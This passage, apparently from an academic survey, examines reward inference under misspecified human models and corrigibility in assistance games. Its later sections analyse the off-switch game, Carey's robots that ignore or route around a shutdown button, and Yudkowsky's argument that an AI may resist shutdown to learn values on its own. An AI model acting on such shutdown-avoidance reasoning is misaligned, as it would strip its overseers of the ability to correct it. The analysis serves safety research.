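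She may also not know θ herself, although the standard game assumes that she sees it at the start. Hadfield-Menell and Lawrence Chan later relaxed this assumption by letting the person discover her tastes as she tries things. A visitor from a society without tea or coffee may pick tea first without preferring it, so the robot should let her try both before drawing conclusions. This handles ignorance of one's own tastes, but not disagreement about what welfare is. Someone still has to decide how much the smoker's pleasure counts towards her welfare, if at all, and her behaviour cannot settle that.

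## Telling a wrong set of rewards from a wrong model of the person

A robot that draws the wrong conclusion from the smoker's evening cigarette may have the wrong candidate rewards or the wrong model of her. It can check both only against her behaviour, so it can mistake an error in one for an error in the other.

### Cake on four evenings out of five

Suppose a woman decides on Sunday to eat no cake that week, and her household robot then sees her eat some on four evenings out of five. Let r be the reward she gets from eating cake minus the reward she gets from leaving it. Let t be the pull of temptation, which affects what she does but not what is good for her. With β = 1, a human model that allows for temptation gives

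P(eats cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r + t)))

This equals 0.8 when r + t = ln 4, or about 1.39. Her choices determine only the sum of r and t. The ordinary Boltzmann-rational model sets t to zero, so a robot that uses it infers that r is 1.39 and buys more cake. If she is better off by 1 without cake, then r is −1 and t is 2.39. The robot's candidates included r = −1, but its model of her led it to infer 1.39 instead.

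The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose she feels no temptation, and eats the cake because her flatmate bakes it and would be hurt if she refused. The robot's candidate rewards cover taste and health but not the flatmate's feelings. From her Sunday plan, the robot has correctly learned that she is better off by 1 without cake if only taste and health count. To explain her evening choices, it sets t to 2.39, concludes that she is weak-willed and hides the cake. The error is in the candidate set, but the robot compensates for it by changing its model of her. When the robot that Milli and colleagues simulated lacked features, it similarly attributed good orders to the person's mistakes.

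She made her Sunday plan with no cake in the room. The robot can use that plan to settle whether she wants the cake only if it assumes that people see their own good more clearly from a distance. The whole week fits that assumption, but it also fits the view that she is strict with herself on Sundays out of guilt and that the evenings show what she enjoys.

### What an observer can misread

In their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a robot may misunderstand what a person can do, what she knows or what she is planning. Any of these mistakes can lead it to infer a wrong reward even if the right one is among its candidates.

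If the robot wrongly thinks the person could have done something, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to. Deciding what counts as an action is also difficult. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what went on in his mind beforehand. A robot that uses a ready-made program to label actions adopts that program's answer, and it can't learn a better one because it never observes the mental processes.

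Mistakes about what the person knows are more familiar. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a robot that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. If she keeps forgetting her passwords, a robot that assumes she remembers them infers that she likes resetting them. A person who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about her preferences.

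People also put off things they care about. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, a person has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, since waiting gains her nothing. But someone who gives tomorrow's tedium half the weight of today's will prefer to wait on every day but the last, however much she values the finished paper.

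One robot in the simulation assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because it now attributed all her behavior to noise. A second robot allowed that she might overweight the present, and never became confident that she didn't care about the paper.

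Long plans make such errors harder to notice. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A robot that thinks she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on every day but the last. Suppose this robot gives boring work a probability of 99 per cent every day. A second robot understands her goal but, because of small errors elsewhere in its model, gives her actual action a probability of only 94 per cent each day. If she repeats the cycle ten times, Bayes' rule favours the first robot's model by more than 350 to 1.

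A robot that understands a person's goal may not predict the details of her work better than one that doesn't. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that it would, but they give a precedent against relying on this. Linguists expected language models that included grammatical structure to outperform models that ignored it, yet when the essay appeared, the best predictors of the next word ignored it. The available data make the problem harder because they are mostly short records of many people. One person who is studying and another who is relaxing may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan.

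### Whether simplicity can separate a reward from irrationality

A robot might try to learn a person's reward and her failings together. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine how far this can go. They use *planner* for the function p that turns a person's reward function R into her behaviour, the policy p(R). The planner therefore contains all of her reasoning, biases and mistakes.

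The robot already knows the person's policy π, which is exactly what she would do in every situation, and its candidate set contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1. It only has to split π into a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

Without further assumptions, the robot can't learn anything about R from the person's policy π, because any reward function fits if the planner returns π whatever reward it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann then use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half of the greatest possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

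A simplicity prior, which favours explanations that a short program can produce, might seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply one to the planner and reward together, and show that three absurd explanations are always close to the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner returns π regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
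- She wants to do anything except what she does. Her reward is −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits. Running that pair produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three explanations. Each explanation is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a constant, which is small in any reasonable programming language.

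By a similar argument, the robot can't distinguish a reward R from its negative, −R, from behaviour alone. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. If p and R fit the woman's behaviour, so do −p and −R. The robot can therefore explain her behaviour by supposing either that she pursues what she wants fairly competently or that she fails, just as consistently, to avoid what she hates.

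Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the explanation people would find reasonable to be more complex than the absurd ones, which they offer as a conjecture. A reasonable explanation has to specify how far the person falls short of her own goals in each situation, and biases vary in detail. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person may change hers in response to an argument.

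This shows that the reasonable explanation is long, but not that a shorter one exists. Human behaviour is complicated, so every program that reproduces it must be long. If something like a reward and a planner does generate people's behaviour, the reasonable pair may be the shortest program, and the absurd pairs, which have to reproduce the same behaviour, may be slightly longer. The argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Changing the signs in a reward function adds almost nothing to its length, and "pick the lowest score" is as short an instruction as "pick the highest". A simplicity prior therefore gives a reward and its opposite similar probabilities, and observing behaviour can't change the odds because the two rewards, each paired with its own planner, predict the same behaviour.

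### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann think a robot might still learn a person's rewards from data if it starts with a few *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that no observation could establish. People must share some of these assumptions, because they routinely judge that someone is acting against her own interests, and they often agree with each other. In the cake example, one such assumption would be that the plans people make in advance show what they want better than the choices they make in front of the cake.

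The robot can ask the woman which explanation is right, but her answer is more behaviour that it has to interpret. The answer may be useful, but people's reports of their own values change with details as trivial as question order, so the robot still needs a model of when to believe her.

Information about how the person thinks could help more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand, which her opponent, Bob, can beat only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob probably lacks the cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win and have taken his confidence to mean that he has them. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read the algorithm she follows could see whether she bases her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner.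 But they would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent his manner.

The human model also has to include the robot's own influence on the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then treats their purchases as evidence that they like the products. Adding more rewards to Θ wouldn't correct this. The designer has to decide which kinds of influence make a choice poor evidence of what someone wants.

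A follow-up essay, *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, goes further and treats attributing preferences as a stance that an observer takes to find out what to satisfy, rather than to predict behaviour better. If so, the observer partly chooses which behaviour to attribute to a person's reward and which to her mistakes, and two careful designers could choose differently without either getting a fact wrong.

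Attempts to learn the planner from data have had mixed results. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) recounts that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, and found this difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a robot can sometimes learn an irrational person's reward better than a perfectly rational person's, provided it knows what form the irrationality takes.

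### How much harm a slightly wrong human model does

Armstrong and Mindermann start by assuming nothing about the planner, but a designer usually starts with a roughly correct model and wants to know whether a small error in it can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that certain conditions rule it out.

They study a robot that picks the single θ that makes the observed actions most likely, and they measure the error in its human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. Their worst-case theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but whose true θ is so far from the inferred one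 that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidates.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers are better for her. She follows the Boltzmann-rational model, except that if her θ is almost zero, she is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from one tiny interval. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, she still picks from it only about once in a million times, so the model is almost perfect. But if the robot's only observation comes from that interval, the robot treats it as an ordinary choice when it is actually overwhelming evidence that θ is almost zero. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice because they had to place the exception exactly where the data fell.

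Their favourable theorem rules out such quirks by requiring both the real and the assumed choice probabilities to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, if raising θ has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. Under this condition,

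expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. The average covers only the states that the person actually visits, with her true reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so work on better human models pays off. The condition is not universal, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

For particular biases, they also bound the divergence itself. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the robot assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

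2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

The bound falls to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it is about 9 nats, while even a model that assumed purely random choice among the five actions would be off by at most 1.6 nats.

The experiments were more encouraging than this bound, because small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. She either underestimated how often she would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, the robot had to infer where the landing pad was.

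Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. They trained a policy to imitate these players and generated data from it. As they moved the robot's human model in stages from near-perfect play towards that policy, the error in the inferred reward shrank. The last stage was the policy that had produced the data, so the test shows that a more accurate human model helps, but not that designers would know how to make their model more accurate. In every experiment, the robot had to learn only one number, and the true value was among its candidates.

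Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Let f be the assumed human model and g the real one, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. They call f *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

- If f produces the same policy from R₁ as g does from R₂, then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The robot's error is therefore at most ε.
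- If f produces the same policy from two reward functions, these are also at most ε apart, so the robot would do well if its model were right.
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the robot never sees behaviour that it considers impossible.
- f and g differ for at least one reward function.

To measure how far apart two reward functions are, Skalse and Abate remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as those from potential shaping, and rescale what remains to length one. Their measure is half the distance between the results, which ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if both functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 if the rescaled functions are opposites. A value of 0.5 means the angle between the rescaled functions is 60 degrees.

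By this definition, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any error in β. The only other errors it tolerates are those where the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward would. The model of a perfectly optimal person fails the second condition for every sufficiently small ε, except in a trivial environment, because two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

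Small changes in behaviour can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose one person values coffee over tea by 0.001 and another values tea over coffee by the same amount. With β = 1, the first chooses coffee 50.025 per cent of the time and the second 49.975 per cent. A tiny error in the human model can make the robot confuse them, although their rewards are opposites. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous human model has this weakness if the candidate set includes all reward functions of some fixed size. Getting the wrong drink would hardly matter to either of these people, but it could matter a great deal to a very erratic person with a strong preference, who behaves the same way.

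Their result on discounting is more surprising. A human model that is unaffected by potential shaping, as all the standard ones are, is not ε-robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, for any ε below 0.5. The earlier kitchen example shows why. A robot that assumes γ = 0.90 can't detect a reward function that adds 4.5 when the cup enters the laptop's zone and subtracts 5 when it leaves on the next step. If the person's real factor is 0.89, the later penalty counts as only 4.45 to her, so each visit leaves a gain of 0.05. If both amounts are multiplied by 1,000, each visit is worth 50 to her, but the robot still can't tell this reward function from one that adds nothing. The same kind of result holds for errors about the effects of the person's actions.

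Hong and colleagues find that a small error in the discount factor does little harm, but Skalse and Abate find that it can do enormous harm. The two papers make different assumptions about the candidates. Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the data best, and in their grid world the candidates differ only in the value of the goal, so none differs from another by potential shaping. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between parameters, because a reward function can be far from its double while a tiny reward function is close to its negative. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity normally holds.

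Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower candidate set might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the designer would then have to make sure it still contained the true reward. Narrowing the set can therefore protect the robot against errors in the human model, but it increases the risk of leaving out what the person wants.

This line of work began with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not and so couldn't distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate's November 2024 article combines results from four conference papers and extends them to wider classes of policies. They still think it unrealistic to eliminate errors in the human model, "except possibly in very narrow domains".

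### What the person could have chosen

To use the Boltzmann-rational model, the robot also needs a list of the options available to the person. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the list is wrong. (Their "choice set" is this list of options, whereas the candidate set is a list of rewards.)

They give the example of someone who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger pack in a dull one. Suppose one candidate reward gives the flashy pack 1 and the dull pack 0, and another does the reverse. A robot that thinks she considered both packs, and takes β to be 1, raises its probability that she prefers flashy packs from 50 to 73 per cent. After five such purchases, the odds are 148 to 1. If the robot knew that she had seen only one pack, its probability would stay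 at 50 per cent. Formally, a mistake about which packs she considered is an error in the human model, but it can occur even if the robot is right about β and every bias.

Freedman and colleagues sort errors in the robot's list of the person's options by whether the list leaves out real options, adds false ones or does both, and by whether the best option among all the listed and real ones is one the person really has. They tested each class in 24 simulated cases on grids with lava and a goal. The true reward was always among the candidates. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, which is negative if the mistaken robot does better.

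| Class | The robot's list of options | Does the person have the best option? | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | leaves out real options | yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | adds false options | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | does both | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | adds false options | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | does both | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the robot's list and the real list turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. A1 errors tended to make the robot overconfident, and A2 errors tended to make it underconfident.

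B3 is much worse than B2 because the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. In one case, the person had only two routes, both poor, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the route she rejected and included shorter routes with less lava that she couldn't take. Her choice was the worst on that list, so the robot concluded that she preferred more lava and longer routes. In B2, the robot's list includes every option she had, so her choice can't be the worst on it as long as her options differed in reward.

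Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less. Milli and colleagues similarly advise including too many features rather than too few. However, Freedman and colleagues drew the lists at random in most of their tests, which they admit is unrealistic. When they simulated a natural bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot's list contained every option she considered plus one route that avoided lava altogether. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average, because the robot assumed that she had considered that route and rejected it.

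### Which difficulty is the main one

Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained the Minecraft assistant, name computation and inaccurate human models as the obstacles to assistance games. We could test whether the set of candidate rewards is a bigger obstacle than either by supposing that designers have solved two of the three problems and asking how much harm the third still does.

A wrong set of candidate rewards can do serious harm on its own. In the kitchen example with three paths, the robot carried the cup close to the person's body even though its model of the person was exact. The calculations were trivial, so a faster computer would not have changed the robot's conclusion.

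A wrong human model can do as much harm as a wrong set of rewards. In the first version of the cake example, the right reward was among the robot's candidates and the robot needed to compute only a logarithm to choose one, yet it bought more cake. Armstrong and Mindermann's robot had every possible reward in its candidate set, complete knowledge of the person's behaviour and no limit on computation, and it still couldn't rule out a loss half as large as the greatest possible one. This is the best argument against calling the candidate set the main difficulty. A designer who left no reward out of the set would still need to know how rewards lead to behaviour.

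Limited computation is a separate problem, which faster machines and better algorithms can reduce. With the right candidate rewards and the right human model, a sufficiently powerful computer could work out what to do. Faster machines and better algorithms also allow larger candidate sets, so some rewards are left out only because computation is limited. But a faster computer can't supply a feature such as the flatmate's feelings if the designer never thought of it and the robot's measurements don't reflect it.

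Researchers who build assistants may rank computation and human models first because of how they test their systems. If they draw a simulated player's goal from the candidate set, the experiment can't show how often real users' goals fall outside that set. The evidence from deployed systems for ranking the candidate set first is also thin, and rests largely on Hadfield-Menell's judgement that missing features have already caused failures. None of the experiments described so far varies all three faults in the same system.

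Which of the two errors matters more probably depends on the task. When an assistant helps with something narrow, such as landing a simulated spacecraft at an unknown spot, a designer can list the possible goals, so errors about how people steer matter more. When the assistant runs a household, she can't list everything the residents care about, and omissions from the candidate rewards are at least as serious as errors in the human model. Both problems are central for such an assistant, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

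## Deference and shutdown when the true reward is excluded

An assistant with the wrong candidate rewards, or the wrong model of the person it assists, would do limited harm if that person could always stop it. Assistance games can provide this safeguard automatically, because an assistant that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to let her switch it off. The assistant loses that reason when its planned action is better than shutdown under every candidate reward.

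### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that is considering an action and has an off switch, which it can disable. Let U be the action's value to the person, where shutdown has a value of 0. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It acts at once, and she receives U.
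- It switches itself off, and she receives 0.
- It announces its plan and waits for her to approve the action or switch it off.

A rational person approves the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting gives her max(U, 0). For every value of U, this is at least as large as both U and 0. The same must be true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to her, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. They are equal only if the robot is certain that U isn't negative, or certain that it isn't positive. Otherwise her decision gives the robot useful information about the sign of U.

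Suppose the robot thinks that U is +4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1. Deferring is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, because she would block the action if U were −8. Now delete the −8 candidate:

| The robot's option | Candidates +4 and −8 | Only +4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| act at once | 1 | 4 |
| switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| defer to a person who never errs | 3 | 4 |
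| defer to a person who errs 10% of the time | 2.5 | 3.6 |

When the robot considers both candidate values, it defers to the human unless she errs at least 40 per cent of the time or asking carries a large penalty. When it considers only +4, it gains nothing by asking, so it acts if there is any penalty for asking or any chance that she errs. It makes the same calculation when the true value is −8.

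Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a robot that waits for the human's decision will follow it. If the robot instead treats her decision as evidence about the reward, deleting the −8 candidate also changes how it interprets "stop". Suppose she errs 1 per cent of the time. When she says "stop", a robot with both candidates raises its probability for −8 from 25 to 97 per cent and obeys, but a robot with only +4 concludes that she has made a mistake.

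If the robot gave −8 a probability of one in a thousand instead of zero, it would ignore her first "stop". If her errors are independent, a second "stop" would raise the probability of −8 to 91 per cent, and the robot would obey.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot certain of a nonzero U, deferring is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Sometimes this is desirable. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a person who makes mistakes and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to defer:

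Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she approves an action of value U, and its slope π′ measures how strongly her decision depends on U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she pressed the switch at random. As σ shrinks, the first term vanishes. Even with a perfectly rational person and a mean of 1, the incentive falls from 0.76 at σ = 3 to 0.08 at σ = 1 and 0.004 at σ = 0.5.

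Designers can't fix this by making every robot extremely uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Their formula assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every range of values, so it doesn't cover a robot that excludes the true value. They leave misspecification to future work.

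Later work weakens the guarantee further, since deference can fail even when the robot's candidate set includes the true reward. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that an AI with information the person lacks sometimes does best to avoid shutdown, even if the person it assists is perfectly rational. She might, for instance, stop a good action because she doesn't know why it is good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the robot's choice as a signal to the person, and recounts the earlier finding that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of her wishes and considers her irrational.

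### Carey's robots

A *corrigible* system cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, even though many goals would give it a reason to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes this definition from Soares and colleagues (2015). They wanted a system that shuts down when told to, doesn't prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't press it itself, and builds only systems that also obey the button.

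*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests whether assistance games produce such a system when the programmers make a mistake. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so she either gains 2 or loses 50. A safe alternative is worth 1. The robot has the correct formula nine times in ten; otherwise, a sign error changes it to 2 + 52θ.

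The faulty robot's candidate values for the risky action are 2 and 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. When θ is 1, the true value is −50, which isn't among the candidates. This happens 5 per cent of the time and contributes −2.5 to the person's average reward. The other cases contribute at most 1.45, so she would be better off without the robot.

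Carey then adds a shutdown button, which she can press after the robot has set out towards the risky action but before it does any damage. He tries several designs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Requirement violated | Person's average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| robot judges each shutdown order | ignores the order | shuts down when told | negative |
| robot's code forces it to obey | shuts down | none | 0.9 |
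| forced to obey, but can avoid the button | goes around the button | doesn't prevent a press | negative |
| same, with a large reward for shutdown | seeks shutdown | doesn't press the button itself | 0 |
| same, with compensation for shutdown; avoiding the button has a small cost | goes to the button and shuts down | none | 0.9 |
| same, with compensation; avoiding the button has a small benefit | goes around the button | doesn't prevent a press | negative |

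The figure of 0.9 comes from a strategy in which she recommends the safe action, which the working robot takes, and orders a shutdown if the robot starts towards the risky one.

The second design resembles the "uncalculated deference" that Filan suggested on AXRP. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the button. The robot has a reason to avoid it because the person sometimes makes mistakes and might press the button when the robot estimates that it should continue.

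Rewarding shutdown fails differently, because even robots with the correct formula pursue the reward and shut down instead of doing anything useful. The reward is 100 in the published version of the paper, Carey (2018), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The last two designs use a simple form of *utility indifference*, a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, in which shutdown earns the robot whatever it expected to earn by continuing. This works if the robot loses 0.01 by avoiding the button, but fails if it gains 0.01. Carey suggests that a robot might gain something by reusing the button's parts. A robot that avoids the button could also build a second robot without one, which would violate the requirement about other systems.

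The earlier guarantees, including Milli and colleagues' result on disobedience, don't apply to the faulty robot because they assume its posterior over θ is correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failures as a sign error, and that a wrong discount factor could cause related ones.

Carey also shows that a robot may not notice its mistake. Milli and colleagues' robot starts by obeying and continues to obey if its model predicts the person's orders badly. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under one name. The person always orders the good action, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly, stops obeying and performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

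Carey concludes that shutdown shouldn't require the prior, the reward function and the robot's classification of actions to all be free of critical errors. He recommends a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the robot's other decisions. Even when the programmers have made large errors elsewhere, the robot should have no reason to remove or ignore this module and some small reason to keep it. He thinks assistance games could probably accommodate this design.

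Researchers have disagreed about how serious the problem is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about robots that judge when to obey. Milli and colleagues argued that this judgement is a feature, while Carey argued that it is a bug. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* calls misspecification a real problem, but adds that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. It also says that Carey's examples didn't lead people to abandon assistance games.

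The average losses in Carey's examples depend on the numbers he chose. If fewer than about 6 per cent of robots had the sign error, the person would gain on average even without a shutdown button. But each faulty robot would still ignore her. Although any method can fail, a shutdown button is meant for cases where something else has already failed, so it should rely on as few other parts as possible.

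### Fully updated deference

Carey's faulty robot has no incentive to obey from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raises a further problem, which he calls *fully updated deference*. Even an assistant uncertain enough to defer now may prefer to avoid shutdown, learn what people want by other means, and then act on its own.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely. People might want blue paperclips (U₁), red paperclips (U₂) or yellow staples (U₃). Their true utility function, V, is none of these. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI takes this as evidence against U₁, but still can't tell whether U₂ or U₃ is right.

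Suppose that under the correct candidate, the best outcome is worth 1 and filling the world with the other product is worth 0. If people take over after a shutdown, they will make many things other than office supplies, but some of these will be the right colour, so suppose this outcome is worth 0.6 under either candidate. Under V, suppose that people taking over is worth 1 and a world full of office supplies is worth 0.

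| The AI's option | Expected value under U₂ and U₃ | Value under V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| guess between red paperclips and yellow staples | 0.5 | 0 |
| make half of each | 0.5 | 0 |
| allow the shutdown | 0.6 | 1 |
| avoid shutdown, learn which product people want, then make it | 1 minus the cost of learning | 0 |

If the last option were unavailable, the AI would allow the shutdown. But if it can avoid shutdown and learning reduces its reward by less than 0.4, it prefers to resist. It can prefer this before it finishes learning, because it can already predict that it will do better by its own standards if it keeps running. V doesn't affect the choice because it isn't among the candidate rewards.

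The off-switch game leaves out this option because the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

Giving the AI uncertainty that it can't resolve would not by itself preserve deference. If the AI believes that people's behaviour reveals nothing about their wishes, it has no reason to treat their use of the off switch as informative, and it will act on the average of its remaining candidate rewards. Yudkowsky argues similarly, in an exchange with Stuart Russell, that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain.

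The objection claims both that deference ends when learning ends and that the AI will have learned the wrong thing. The off-switch example shows why these claims need separate answers. For the robot that considers both +4 and −8 possible and works for a person who errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 2.5. If the robot can disable the switch and determine U with certainty at a loss of 0.2, doing so is worth 2.8, so it stops deferring. The person gains 0.3 on average, as long as the true value is one of those two.

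Suppose the only candidates are +4 and +1, and the true value is −8. The robot may spend a long time learning which candidate better predicts the human's behaviour, as in Berk's result, but both are positive, so it will act either way and she will lose 8. The harm comes from excluding the true value, and she cannot prevent it once the robot stops deferring to her.

### Whether the objection assumes what it sets out to show

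Russell replies that the paperclip example depends on an absurd prior, because the AI can become certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers gave every better one a probability of zero. He thinks the example shows only what researchers already knew, that a machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

If the prior includes V, the AI's refusal to defer looks less alarming. An AI that has learned V and acts on it will allow a shutdown whenever shutdown is best under V. If it refuses, the person who wants to switch it off is mistaken by her own standards, so she loses nothing by being unable to correct it. But this requires more than including V among the candidates. The AI also needs a model of human behaviour under which the evidence favours V, and it must not do irreversible damage before it has enough evidence.

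Russell also argues that the prior needn't include V exactly. An AI that maximises a slightly different utility function, under which people still get 99.9 per cent of what V could have given them, would probably serve them much better than their own efforts. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* had claimed that the objection applies even if the learned utility differs from the true one by 0.1 per cent. Russell's figure measures how much people lose when the AI acts on the wrong utility function, while the other measures the difference between the functions themselves. A small difference between two functions can lead to a large loss, as it did in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, so Russell's reassurance holds only if designers can establish that the loss is small.

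The strength of Yudkowsky's objection therefore depends on whether anyone can specify a prior and an updating rule that lead to a good enough utility function. He expects every rule that anyone currently knows how to state to end up far from human values. Russell considers it progress to specify a method for finding people's values instead of the values themselves, just as writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct is progress over guessing a square root. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule would probably be much simpler than a full description of human preferences. But he points out that an AI won't let anyone fix an error in the rule it follows.

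The most important limit on what uncertainty about rewards can provide is that it gives the AI no lasting reason to leave the off switch alone if the rule would never learn V. People need the switch in that case, but not once the rule has fully learned V. Assuming that the prior includes V sets aside one of the errors that a shutdown button should guard against.

Russell questions whether an AI that only wants to keep observing is dangerous. If its observation is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem, and if it isn't, the off-switch argument gives the AI a reason to ask permission. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will protect itself now because it expects to act later. Which of them is right again depends on the candidate set. If every candidate reward ranks letting the AI observe and then act above switching it off, and people try to switch it off anyway, the AI has to attribute their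 decision to a mistake. If the set includes V, their decision is instead evidence for V.

Temporary deference can still be valuable. An assistant that knows little about people has many questions left to ask, and while it is asking them, its designers can test and replace it. They may even improve their methods of learning values quickly enough to keep pace with more capable systems. But this only helps if the assistant doesn't already foresee that resisting would be better by its own standards.

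### Recent proposals for corrigible assistance

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) addresses a case in which a person can't correct a robot even though her goal is among its candidates. The person and the robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. She places the third, and the robot places the fourth. Goal A requires both remaining blocks to go on the side. Goal B requires one on the side and one on top, in either order.

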